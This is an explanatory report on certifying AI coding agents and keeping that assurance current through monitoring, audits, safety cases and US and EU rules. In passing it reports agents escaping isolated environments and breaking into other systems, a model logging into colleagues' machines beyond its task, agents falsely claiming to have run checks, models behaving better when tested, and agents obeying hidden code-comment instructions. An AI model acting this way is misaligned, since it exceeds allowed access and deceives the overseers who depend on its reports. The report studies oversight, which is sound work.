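Better tests often cover conditions that earlier ones left out. If all 1,000 of the coding agent's test tasks began with an empty memory, they could not have revealed the failures that Al-Tawaha and colleagues found by filling the memory first. In *SafeTune*, one method for repairing the safety of fine-tuned models reduced a model's score on a set of maths problems to zero, and the researchers noticed only because they measured ability as well as safety. An issuer who measured only refusals could have approved a repaired model that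 was no longer much use.

Sometimes the new evidence comes from old records, such as the logs in which Anthropic found its models' three break-ins.

The evidence for a certificate can also weaken without any sign that the agent has misbehaved. If the testers learn that their grader misses half of all breaches, the 0.3 per cent bound doubles to 0.6 per cent. The agent may be as good as the issuer thought, but a company that required a rate below 0.5 per cent no longer has the evidence it asked for.

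A certificate can go out of date when the standard changes, even if the agent and the test results stay the same. Suppose the company decides that "reports truthfully what it did" should include every failed attempt, but the agent has always reported only the finished work. The certificate is still correct under the old rule, but someone who reads it with the new rule in mind will believe something the issuer never checked.

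To prevent this mistake, an issuer has to record which version of the standard it used, and model providers seldom make that easy. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers ties its usage policy to a particular version of a model. The policies cover the whole service, so an outsider can't tell which revision applied to the model in a safety report, or whether it still applies. If a certificate required the coding agent to follow "the provider's policy" without naming a version, its meaning would change each time the provider edited the policy.

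### Would freezing the agent help?

A company might try to avoid all this by freezing the coding agent. It would keep the same weights, instructions, tools and permissions for as long as it used the agent, so no material change would put the certificate out of date.

Freezing a model does prevent some of the problems, including losses from fine-tuning, and Bakman and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply if nobody updates the model. It is also possible to check that a model has stayed the same. Abraham and Bucknall found one hosting company, Replicate, that identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so a customer can confirm that it is still using the version that a tester examined. With most providers, the customer would have to trust the provider's assurance or run a model with public weights on its own computers.

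Memory is harder to freeze. The company could erase it after every task, but the agent would then have to relearn how the three programs work each time. The company could instead give the agent a fixed set of notes and ask the issuer to test the agent with those notes. Either way, material accumulates in memory during a long task, so the agent can drift before the next reset.

Freezing removes only part of the first cause and none of the other three. Mayoral-Vilches's camera was frozen too, and attackers still improved. The engineers' requests will change as the company's programs change, testers will find better methods, and the company will revise its rules.

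Freezing the agent can make some problems worse. If a tester discovers that the agent obeys instructions hidden in code comments, the company can keep the frozen agent with a known fault, or ask the developer to retrain the model and give up the old test record. It could also leave the weights alone and remove the agent's internet access, so that a hidden instruction could do less damage. But the permissions are part of the certified agent, so this would change the agent too.

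## What does continuing assurance add to a one-time certificate?

The issuer has to keep checking after signing the coding agent's certificate, because the certificate can become inaccurate even if the agent is frozen. A one-time certificate records that the agent met the standard in March. With continuing assurance, the certificate also lists the conditions the approval depends on, who is monitoring them, and what happens to the approval if one fails. Brundage and colleagues want audits of AI companies to work this way because an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

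### Writing down what the approval depends on

*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes a large aerospace firm that had no such list. In the firm's legal department, an agent built by staff without engineering training had begun to handle sensitive work. When somebody asked how the firm would find out if the agent stopped working properly, and who would be told, nobody knew.

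Levy and Berger start with a dependency map, which lists everything the agent needs, including its model, instructions, data sources, permissions and schedule. From the map they derive a "readiness contract", a set of observable conditions that must hold before anyone treats the agent as ready. For an agent that extracts data from technical documents, the conditions might be that it can reach the documents, its tools return the expected fields, and a named person is responsible for it. If a condition fails, the agent's next answer may still be right, but the company has lost part of its reason to rely on the agent.

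A certificate of alignment has to cover more than a readiness contract, which covers whether an agent works. The issuer of the coding agent's certificate would also need conditions about the evidence and the agent's surroundings.

| Condition | How someone would notice a failure | When to check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is the version the issuer tested | The provider announces a change, or the model's word probabilities shift | Hourly | Suspend the approval until a retest |
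| The agent can't open the payroll file | A scan of its permissions | At every change of permissions | Remove the access, or test the agent with it |
| Engineers read each change before approving it | The company plants a faulty change and sees whether anyone stops it | Monthly | Require a second engineer's approval |
| At most one task in 10,000 contains hidden instructions | A filter searches the code that the agent reads | Daily | Limit the agent to code the company wrote |
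| The grader catches nine breaches in ten | Testers plant breaches for it to find | Before each round of tests | Recalculate the bound, and withdraw the approval if it is too high |

Sometimes nobody can check a condition, for example when a provider won't reveal how it has set up a model. Levy and Berger built a prototype auditor from a language model and instructed it to report such conditions as unknown, not as passed. Its decisions matched the expected ones in six scenarios, but Levy and Berger wrote the scenarios themselves and didn't measure how often the auditor misses problems or raises false alarms. They also point out that such an auditor can drift like the agents it checks, so it needs to be checked too.

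### What counts as a material change?

Brundage and colleagues describe "live certification", in which each certificate states its conditions and which changes are material. After a material change, the issuer flags or downgrades the certificate until someone has reviewed it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, however, that there is no consensus on what should trigger recertification. Accountants have conventions for how large an error in a company's accounts must be before it matters to investors, but nobody has an equivalent for changes in an agent's behaviour.

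OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires the company to revise its safety report on a model if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI also reconsiders the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. Under this wording, if an update made a model less honest about its work without changing its capabilities, OpenAI might not have to revise the report until the next six-monthly check.

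InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed another trigger. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. The thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A coding agent could therefore become much better at getting around its permissions without crossing a threshold. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures.

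An issuer could avoid the problem by treating every change as material, but full retests are expensive. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a compromise for "autonomy certificates", which state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The scale runs from one, where the user directs all the work, to five, where the user can only watch or switch the agent off. The coding agent works alone but needs an engineer to approve each change, so it is roughly at level four.

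To get a certificate, the developer submits the agent with an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent won't act with more autonomy than its level allows. A third party then runs private tests. If the agent's model, instructions, tools or surroundings change, the developer has to repeat the procedure, although Feng and colleagues would allow a faster route for minor updates.

The faster route is risky if nobody knows which updates are minor. Suppose the issuer runs only 200 tasks after an update that the developer calls minor. The issuer has an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one breach if the update has raised the breach rate to 1 per cent, but only an 18 per cent chance if it has raised the rate to 0.1 per cent. The size of an update isn't a reliable guide to its effects, since Bakman and colleagues built models that misbehaved after a single small update on harmless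 data. The faster route makes more sense for changes with limited and well-understood effects, such as removing a permission.

### How often to check, and how deeply

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company as often as it tends to change. Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A training run, release or serious incident would trigger its own review. Automated monitoring would continuously track what changes fastest, including software settings and users' habits. The issuer of the coding agent's certificate could similarly interview the engineers every six months, retest the agent with each new model, and run hourly checks with a program.

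They also define four levels of assurance, which differ in how much an auditor can see and for how long.

| Level | Duration and access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly sending queries to one system | Gaps between written policy and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | At least months, with internal documents, staff interviews and a check that the deployed model is the audited one | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample |
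| 3, high | Several years, with full access and extensive monitoring | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that no expert has thought of |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that only level 1 was achievable, and that levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if large investments began soon. Level 3 certificates would lapse automatically after a material change. They estimate, with what they call great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 would cost $1 million or more, and the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year.

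These prices are for auditing a leading AI developer. A company with one coding agent would pay for a much smaller audit, but it would still depend on the audit of the developer, because it can't see how the developer trained the model.

A higher assurance level gives more confidence in the auditor's conclusions, but it doesn't mean the agent is better aligned. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain even at level 3. An auditor with full access could confirm that a developer ran every test it claimed to run and still not know what the model would do in a situation none of the tests covered.

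Audits can also be too slow. If a developer releases a new model every eight weeks and an audit takes six, an auditor who starts on release day can vouch for the current model only a quarter of the time. Brundage and colleagues want companies to tell auditors about changes in advance, so that auditors can start before release.

### The coding agent gets a new model

Suppose the provider replaces the coding agent's model in the fourth month of the certificate. The hourly check detects the change, and the approval is suspended.

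The company may not want to stop work altogether during the retest. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (Britto, 2026) proposes tying an agent's permissions to the current state of the evidence. An agent with weak evidence might prepare a change but not merge it into the shared code. With better evidence, it could merge the change, but a person would still have to approve its release. If the evidence became invalid, the permissions would shrink automatically. The coding agent, for example, would work on a copy of the company's programs until the retest was finished. Britto presents this as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet shown that such a system works.

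The issuer then works out which evidence the change has made out of date. The permission scan still holds, because permissions don't depend on the model. The exercise with planted faults probably holds too, unless the new model explains its changes so persuasively that engineers stop reading them. The 1,000 test tasks no longer count, so the issuer needs 1,000 new ones, including some where the agent has a full memory and some that it can't finish within the rules. Britto warns that tests, code and reviews produced by the same family of models may all repeat the same misinterpretation, so the issuer shouldn't let the new model write its own tests.

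Suppose the agent stays in its folders and leaks nothing, but in three tasks it reports running a check that it never ran. The true rate of false reporting could then plausibly be as high as about 0.8 per cent. The issuer could narrow the approval by requiring engineers to rerun every check themselves, or the company could go back to the old model if the provider still offers it. If neither is practical, the issuer should withdraw the certificate.

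OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra had similar faults. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas, honesty about its own actions and asking permission before going ahead. An issuer who had transferred the older model's certificate would have vouched for the new model on both.

### Safety cases that stay open

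*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as covering a system "in a given context", so if the context changes, someone has to check whether the argument still holds. A developer can therefore keep the safety case up to date and stop relying on the system when part of the argument fails.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes continuing assurance during training. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

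卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes a safety case that covers alignment training, containment and live monitoring. A member of another team looks for flaws in the case, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. The company also needs a plan for pausing all affected runs as soon as a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case.

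The dissenting report is probably the most useful part, because the team that writes the case wants the run to go ahead. But the reviewers all work for OpenAI, so under the ISO/IEC definitions the outcome is a declaration, not a certificate. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a separate process for deployment, in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release.

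In August 2026, OpenAI also reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the models' behaviour and the safeguards. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

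Restoring an approval requires a judgement about which remaining failures are acceptable. When OpenAI redeployed a model for long tasks, it replayed a small set of internal jobs in which the model had earlier misbehaved, this time with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model noticed a resource was missing, logged in to other machines under the same employee's account and tried to get into colleagues' machines, without a good reason. Leaving the assigned folders like this would breach the coding agent's standard, so a different issuer might have refused to restore the approval.

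### Aircraft and medical software

Aviation regulators have long experience of approving things that keep changing. They approve an aircraft's design, but operators must also inspect and maintain each aircraft on a schedule, and manufacturers must report serious defects. If a defect could affect other aircraft of the same design, the regulator can order their owners to inspect, repair or stop flying them. Brundage and colleagues note that an aviation organisation must also seek an amendment to its own certificate if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

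Even this system sometimes responds too late. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US regulator ordered changes to the flight manual. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after a second one crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical software in advance. A manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the planned changes, how it will test them and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of a program that detects strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner, and to release the new version only if it still detects a set percentage of strokes that specialists have confirmed.

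A similar plan for the coding agent could specify the tests that a new model has to pass before the company switches to it, which would shorten the gap after each update. However, the stroke program does one job, and specialists can say what the right answers are, while the coding agent's standard covers an open-ended range of actions. The experiments on emergent misalignment also found that even narrow retraining can change behaviour in unrelated areas, so a plan that lists the intended changes to a model cannot list all their side effects.

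The comparison with aircraft fails for other reasons. Engineers know a lot about how metal fatigues, so they can schedule an inspection before a crack becomes dangerous. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a model's tendencies change. A model may also behave better when it is being inspected, which a wing can't do. AI developers can switch off every hosted copy of a faulty model at once, an advantage over airlines, which have to repair aircraft one at a time, but all those copies share the same faults.

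### What a monitor can prevent

Suppose a provider's agent fails once in 100,000 runs, and customers start 100,000 runs a day. The provider can expect about one failure a day, or 365 a year. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of failures will catch about 292 and miss about 73. If the monitor reviews what the agent has already done, it will catch those 292 only after they have begun.

How much the monitor helps depends on whether people can undo the damage. Let F be the number of failures in a year, c the share that the monitor catches, L₁ the cost of a failure it catches, and L₂ the cost of one it misses. The expected cost is

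F × [c L₁ + (1 − c) L₂].

In an invented example, a wrongly deleted file costs $100 if someone notices in time to restore it from a backup and $10,000 if nobody does. A monitor cuts the yearly cost of these failures from $3.65 million to about $760,000. Now suppose each failure is instead a leak of payroll data that costs $10,000 whether or not anyone notices. Catching these leaks saves nothing, although it may help the company prevent later ones. Continuing assurance is therefore much more useful for recoverable harms than for irreversible ones.

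Fast detection helps when harm takes several steps. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed its records of the Hugging Face incident through new monitoring. In the replay, the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had designed the monitoring after studying that incident, so the replay was a favourable test. The September escape is a better test because it was new. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to IT之家, OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command to do so.

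Fifteen minutes is too long if the coding agent can email the payroll file in one second, so the company needs to check such actions before they take effect. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for vehicles and drones that watches the AI controller and switches to a simpler, verified controller when it detects unsafe behaviour. A company could likewise hold every outgoing message until a program has checked it. If that program also caught only 80 per cent of leaks, the provider's customers would still suffer 73 leaks a year, so they would do better to deny the agent access to the payroll file.

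Monitoring takes computing power and staff time. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its system adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. Staff alerted to a likely breach of a critical security boundary are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If a monitor with this rule wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the provider's harmless runs, staff would get about 100 false alarms a day, or four an hour, and fewer than 1 per cent of all alarms would be real. Levy and Berger recommend light checks for informal agents and stricter ones where mistakes would be serious.

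A monitor can also help detect when an agent has become worse. If the agent fails once a day, the monitor should catch an average of 0.8 failures a day. If a model update makes failures ten times as common, the monitor should catch eight. Suppose the provider suspends the agent whenever the monitor catches four or more failures in a day. If failures occur independently, the provider would have about a 96 per cent chance of suspending the worsened agent on the first day, and would suspend an unchanged agent only about once every 110 days. The worsened agent would still fail about ten times on that first day, or fewer if the provider suspended it partway through.

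### Is monitoring just more testing?

Monitoring mostly produces behavioural evidence, so a sceptic could say it has the same weakness as tests. A log of a million real tasks is still finite. Arvan's system that behaves well until it gains power would have a clean log until then, just as it would have a clean test record.

Continuing assurance draws on real use, which is a better sample than a test. The tasks come from the company's own work, so testers don't have to guess what engineers will ask or imitate their tools. An agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test will misbehave in real use, where a monitor can catch it. The conditional agent in Santos-Grueiro's simulation failed in nearly half of the runs that represented real use. A monitor that caught 80 per cent of those failures would have had about a 99 per cent chance of exposing the agent within ten such runs.

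Real use can also provide a larger sample than the original tests. A coding agent that does 100 tasks a day will finish about 18,000 during a six-month certificate. If the monitor can catch 80 per cent of failures and flags none in that time, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(0.8 × 18,000), or about 0.02 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent from the original tests. But those tasks are evidence about only one version of the agent, so the count restarts when the model changes. A company that switches models every two months would never have more than about 6,000 tasks as evidence for each version.

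Monitors can also use evidence from inside the model. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's system examines internal activity at every token the model produces, then passes possible problems to automated investigators that review the model's actions and any available reasoning. Such a monitor might detect a dangerous plan before the agent acts on it, though the methods for reading internal activity still miss a lot.

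The sceptic is still right about some agents. A monitor that depends on logs won't catch an agent that misbehaves only where nobody keeps them. A false report that convinces an engineer may also get past the monitor, in which case more monitoring won't reveal it. Logs also can't show how the agent would handle a new power, such as a connection to the company's bank. The issuer would have to treat that connection as a material change and test the agent before the company enables it.

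## What do existing certificates and audits attest?

By late 2026, governments, standards bodies and companies had created or planned many ways of checking AI systems. None of the main ones certifies that an agent is aligned. Most examine how a company manages risk, though the European Union's AI Act deals with products. A private standard called AIUC-1 comes closest to the coding agent's certificate because auditors test the agent itself.

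| Scheme | What the examiner checks, and against what | Who examines it | How often | What a good result concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A "high-risk" system, against the Act's requirements | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body | Before sale, and after a substantial modification | The product |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's arrangements for managing AI, against an international standard | An outside certification body | Every three years, with yearly checks in between | The company's process |
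| AIUC-1 | An agent and the controls around it, against a private standard | An outside auditor | Tests every quarter | The agent's conduct in the tests, and the company's process |
| Illinois SB 315 | A large developer's compliance with the state's rules on safety frameworks | An outside auditor the developer hires | Yearly from 2028 | The company's process |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law | A registered auditor | No schedule in either law | The company's process |

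### Products under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest product rules on high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, assess students or decide who gets credit. The coding agent would probably not be in this group, since it only maintains three internal programs. But a company that wanted to sell an applicant-ranking system built on the same model would first have to complete a conformity assessment.

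The assessment covers risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system and issues a declaration rather than a certificate. Outside bodies assess some other systems, such as the AI in certain medical devices, and issue certificates that can last up to five years.

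The Act doesn't require alignment, though some of its requirements overlap with it. The provider must deal with known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and people must be able to oversee and stop the system. A ranking system that resisted being switched off would therefore break the rules. But a claim of alignment also covers situations that nobody has foreseen, and the Act doesn't require the provider to prove how its system would behave in those.

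The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change counts as substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance are exempt, much like those in the FDA's change control plans.

This definition is hard to apply to a retrained model. The provider must know whether an update affected compliance to decide whether it needs a new assessment, and finding out may require many of the same tests as the assessment. A provider that assumes an update is harmless could skip both the tests and the assessment. A change in the system's surroundings, such as more skilled attackers, doesn't count as a modification, although the provider must keep monitoring the product after sale and report serious incidents.

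The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, like the one inside the coding agent, and doesn't require a conformity assessment for them. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers includes loss of human control among those risks. This is probably as close as the EU's rules come to alignment, and a developer that follows them doesn't receive a certificate of alignment.

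### Management systems and tests of agents

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to manage its AI. The company has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide how to address them, check whether its measures work, and correct those that don't. ISO writes the standard, but other organisations issue the certificates.

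If the coding agent's provider holds one of these certificates, a customer can infer that, at the last audit, the provider had people responsible for AI risks and a procedure for handling problems. The certificate doesn't show how often the agent fails. The provider could follow all its procedures and still sell an agent that opens the payroll file, if those procedures didn't reveal the problem.

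AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also works on insurance for them. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the company and the American accountants' body AICPA now offer AIUC-1 certification together with SOC 2, a long-established examination of a service company's controls. The offering includes quarterly technical tests of the agent. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments, so she has an interest in the demand for them.

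Quarterly tests of a particular agent are much better evidence about that agent than an audit of its maker's procedures. But an auditor tests for particular failures, such as leaking data, and a clean result has all the limits of any passed test, including the agent's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If the provider changes the model the day after a test, the customer could rely on the old model's results for nearly three months, unless the change prompts a retest. An AIUC-1 certificate therefore supports a claim about specified failures, which is much narrower than a claim of alignment.

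### What the new American laws ask auditors to check

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of leading AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement applies to companies that develop frontier models, the most capable AI models, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

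These developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". Its subjects include how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, the developer's cybersecurity and internal governance, and the risks from the developer's own use of its models (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, each developer must hire a third party every year to conduct "an independent audit of compliance" with the section on frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026, quoting the law). The auditor reports whether the developer complied.

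Such an auditor could find that a developer promised to investigate warning signs and then ignored them. This would be useful, since OpenAI missed several before the Hugging Face breach. However, developers write their own frameworks, and a developer that follows its framework may still have a misaligned agent.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a first penalty would be at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a bad report may matter more than the fine.

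California took a different approach with two laws that its governor signed on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, sets up a system for recognising competent auditors, which it calls "independent verification organisations". By 1 January 2028, a state agency must decide how it will designate them, and it can later suspend or end a designation. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that assesses internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law. No developer has to hire one of these organisations. The agency must also publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

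The companion law, AB 1405, concerns the auditors' conduct. The agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The nearest thing to a certificate in the two laws is a signed and dated statement that the *audit* followed the law, which the auditor must give the client.

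Lawmakers had considered something much closer to a certificate for AI systems. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises earlier drafts, in which private organisations would have certified the safety of models and applications and withdrawn certification from those that fell short. The organisations would have needed plans for reducing risks such as cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, and models acting autonomously or copying themselves out of a company's control. If a certified model injured somebody, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* describes a later draft with a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard".

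The final law includes none of this. Under it, a court may treat an audit as relevant to a case but not as conclusive. California will therefore recognise auditors without stating that any model is safe, which is sensible while nobody knows how to support such a statement.

More rules may follow. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license AI auditors, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws and testified in favour of California's. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reported that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of experts to recommend by November 2026 whether the state should require evaluators inside the leading AI companies and set standards for an adequate audit.

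*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published that month, examines how California should carry out an earlier law, SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety frameworks. It describes an approach in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, while another writer works for Transluce, which assesses OpenAI's models. These ties suggest that the field is small and that experts with no ties to the companies will be hard to find, though they don't show that any of the three was biased.

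The main commitment at the national level is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, several leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outsiders assess whether the controls work. A committee of independent board members is supposed to oversee the findings. Desai mainly criticizes the accord for not defining who is qualified to make the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Even a rigorous assessment under the accord would cover a company's controls, not the alignment of its agents.

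### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that his company would do the same, giving evaluators what he called "employee-like access".

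A dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about that promise. At the start of October, the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him only that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

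OpenAI rejected this account. Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the fired researchers described in their open letter. Financial Express quotes their statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also said they generally keep employment matters private, so outsiders can't check which account is right.

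The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That didn't happen. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four assessors, along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work:

- Apollo Research will study selected models, including unreleased ones, to judge whether they might covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
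- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish what it discovers.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment evaluations that OpenAI performs after a model's main training.

These assessments come closer to examining alignment than any of the laws do. Depending on the task, the assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training, and can talk to the people responsible. Apollo's question is especially close to the one a certifier would have to answer, but Apollo will assess certain models over a limited period, and OpenAI doesn't describe the programme as certification.

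Critics say the access is much narrower than what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such programmes exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

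The rule about employees matters more because of the October dispute. An employee who thinks OpenAI is ignoring a problem could raise it with Apollo only with OpenAI's knowledge, weeks after the company dismissed two people who say it objected to their contacts with outsiders. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, a cautious employee might say nothing. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a million documents but no access to people "can't get anything done".

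The announcement also covers dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible and their investigations valuable, and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. But he points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge, which he thinks the programme doesn't meet.

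Full access could make it harder for evaluators to criticise the company's staff. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls desks inside the company "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" because evaluators may come to see the staff as friends. Edwards also expects commercial and political considerations to influence redactions, even under Anthropic's rule.

The agent might also behave differently depending on who seems to be using it. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work for an AI company. An evaluator who works through OpenAI's own systems could look like such an employee, so the agent might be more careful with the evaluator than with a customer.

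### Who pays the auditor?

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into products and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. If one agency wouldn't give a product the top grade, AAA, the bank could go to another. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl expects a market in AI verification to fail in the same way. He points out that the agencies had government approval, just as licensed AI verifiers would. He argues that leniency made business sense because a strict agency lost customers immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened to close the firm.

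A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose a verifier earns a fee f from a developer and will lose the fee if it refuses to pass a doubtful system. If it passes the system, there is a probability p that the failure comes to light and costs the verifier its licence, worth L. A verifier that cares only about money will refuse when

pL > f.

With a fee of $1 million and a licence worth $20 million, p must exceed 5 per cent. If the penalty comes ten years later and the firm values each year's money 10 per cent less than the previous year's, the licence is worth only about $7 million to the firm today, and p must exceed 14 per cent. A rare catastrophe might be far less likely than that, so the threat of losing the licence would have little effect.

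Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, argues for licensed verifiers. As Scholl summarises it, the government would set standards for outcomes and license private organisations to check compliance, and developers who chose to take part would get some protection from lawsuits. Freedman argues that this would separate technical facts from political choices about what to require. California's SB 813 began as a version of his idea, and the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source.

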